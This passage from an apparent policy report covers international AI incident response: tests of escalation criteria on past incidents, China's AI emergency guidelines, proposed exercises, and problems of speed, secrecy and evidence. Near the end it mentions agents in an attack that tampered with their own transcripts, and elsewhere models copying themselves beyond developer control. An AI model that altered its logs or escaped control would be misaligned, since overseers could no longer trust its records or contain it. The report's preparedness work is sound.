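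The last case is part of the one above it, so the test covers fewer than ten independent incidents.

In two of the three discarded cases, the assessors don't seem to have followed their own rules. The framework excludes no field of use, yet they discarded the Israeli case because it was military. They estimated its severity at level 5, so it would have escalated if they hadn't discarded it. They suggest a "refer out" option that would send such cases to military or national security bodies instead of discarding them.

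The assessors also closed the ricin case too early. AI's role was unknown, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. Under step 1, assessors should keep an unclear case open while they investigate, but they discarded this one and then asked whether the framework needed a "hold for investigation" status. If a chatbot had helped with the poison, step 3 would have required immediate escalation.

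Discarding the Tumbler Ridge case follows from step 1 of the flowchart, because the team treated ChatGPT as a possible source of warning and not as a cause. But the same paper uses the shooting to argue for escalating before harm is confirmed, even though its flowchart would not have helped in that case.

The severity scale worked poorly in the Grok and chatbot cases. It measures physical and financial damage better than distress or humiliation, and it doesn't treat harm to a child as more serious than the same harm to an adult. In the Grok case, AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the images it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. The paper's step-by-step record still rates the total harm at level 3, while its discussion rates it at level 4 or 5. The record rates the chatbot case at level 4, but the discussion says it never reached that level.

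Both cases escalated anyway because the harm crossed borders. The discrepancies still matter, because if one research team with plenty of time can reach two answers about the same incident, officials in different countries will probably disagree. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable thresholds in advance and testing them on real cases.

The Russian cases exposed another weakness in the framework. Each new event must fall within a set time of the previous one, so a gap of a few months can break the chain, and there is no way to reopen it when new evidence appears. Gomez and Machado also note, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that some influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them, so an international response system also needs a way to receive reports from outside the AI industry.

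### What China has prepared

China already has a general system for national emergencies that it can extend to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks that call for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

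Zhang and colleagues suggest further measures for each phase. Many would suit other countries too.

| Phase | Selected proposals |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability; open dedicated channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; have computing providers watch for models copying themselves without permission |
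| Response and rescue | Restrict public and internal access to a dangerous model; call in outside experts approved beforehand |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without blaming individuals; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

Including computing providers in an emergency response is valuable because they may be able to cut off a copy of a model that the developer no longer controls. To do this at night, a provider would need to know which official can make such a request and how to check that it is genuine.

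The paper is more detailed on prevention than on response. Zhang and colleagues say their main interest is more like making buildings fire-resistant than adding fire escapes. They acknowledge that China's current rules mostly deal with content and ordinary security, so having a plan for AI emergencies doesn't mean the country is ready for a catastrophic one.

The response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gives some evidence of how quickly Chinese authorities can act. After the agent spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. These precautionary restrictions applied to organisations the state controls, and finding and stopping an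 agent on thousands of private machines would be much harder.

### Exercises and standing capacity

Several parts of a wider response system exist, while others are still recommendations.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Information sharing among six large developers | In place since March 2025 |
| Incident reports to governments | Required in California and the EU; New York follows in January 2027 |
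| Chinese emergency guidelines for generative AI | Issued in September 2025 |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced in September 2026 |
| Shared criteria for international escalation | Proposed by Gomez and colleagues and tested on paper |
| Approved outside experts who can help a developer in an emergency | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues |
| Regular exercises based on past incidents | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues |

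Some governments and companies may already do what the last two rows recommend. METR and Redwood Research sent staff to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but they first arrived nine days after OpenAI discovered its role, and they came to investigate rather than to help with containment. Emergency experts would need security clearance, confidentiality terms and access to logs arranged beforehand. They would also need their own computing power, since METR and Redwood had to get theirs from OpenAI.

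Expert discussion helps with preparation, but it can't replace practice. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) draws on sessions in which experts discussed unacceptable risks and the institutions needed to prepare for serious incidents for several hours. The ten test cases were closer to an exercise, but the researchers already knew how each incident had ended. The researchers want developers, officials and other groups to work through cases together.

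A realistic exercise could replay the Medicare breach. At 2:42 a.m., a developer phones a government contact to report that its agent has run commands on a public server. The organisers time how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect the server, then the national cyber agency, then the minister's office. They wait six hours before revealing whether the agent took any credentials, to see whether officials replace them immediately or wait to be sure. In a second round, the server belongs to another country, and the first government has to decide whether to call that country's government.

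The same exercise would be a good test of the US–China channel. Officials on both sides would need to know which incidents justify a call, who answers and what they may disclose about a model their country considers strategically important.

### Speed, secrecy and evidence

International coordination may be too slow to contain an AI incident. Gomez and colleagues estimate that it takes hours to days. They compare this with the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one large sale and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Regulators responded with automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. AI developers and cloud companies need similar automatic controls, because governments can't meet in time to stop an agent.

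In the hours that follow, governments can still warn other possible victims, trace copies of a model and ask a foreign cloud company to act. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising these steps in a crisis would probably take too long. It recommends preparing tools for specific situations in advance, including draft commitments that states could adopt quickly without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty. One such draft might let a government ask another to suspend a stolen model for 48 hours while both examine the evidence. States could still refuse to sign it during a crisis, but they wouldn't lose time drafting it.

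Secrecy is harder to deal with because a company may fear lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets, and a government may not want a rival to learn what a model can do. Some secrecy is also necessary until a flaw is patched, but everyone at risk could still learn immediately which product is affected and how to protect it.

Governments also depend on the developer for evidence. In the Claude Code espionage case, Anthropic built the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify its main claims. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the available data for nearly all ten incidents, most often because AI developers held the missing records. They doubt that developers would share these records without a legal duty.

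Access to the developer's logs would help but may not be enough, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their transcripts. Investigators should compare the developer's transcripts with network records from the victim and the cloud provider, and ask all three on the first day to preserve their records.
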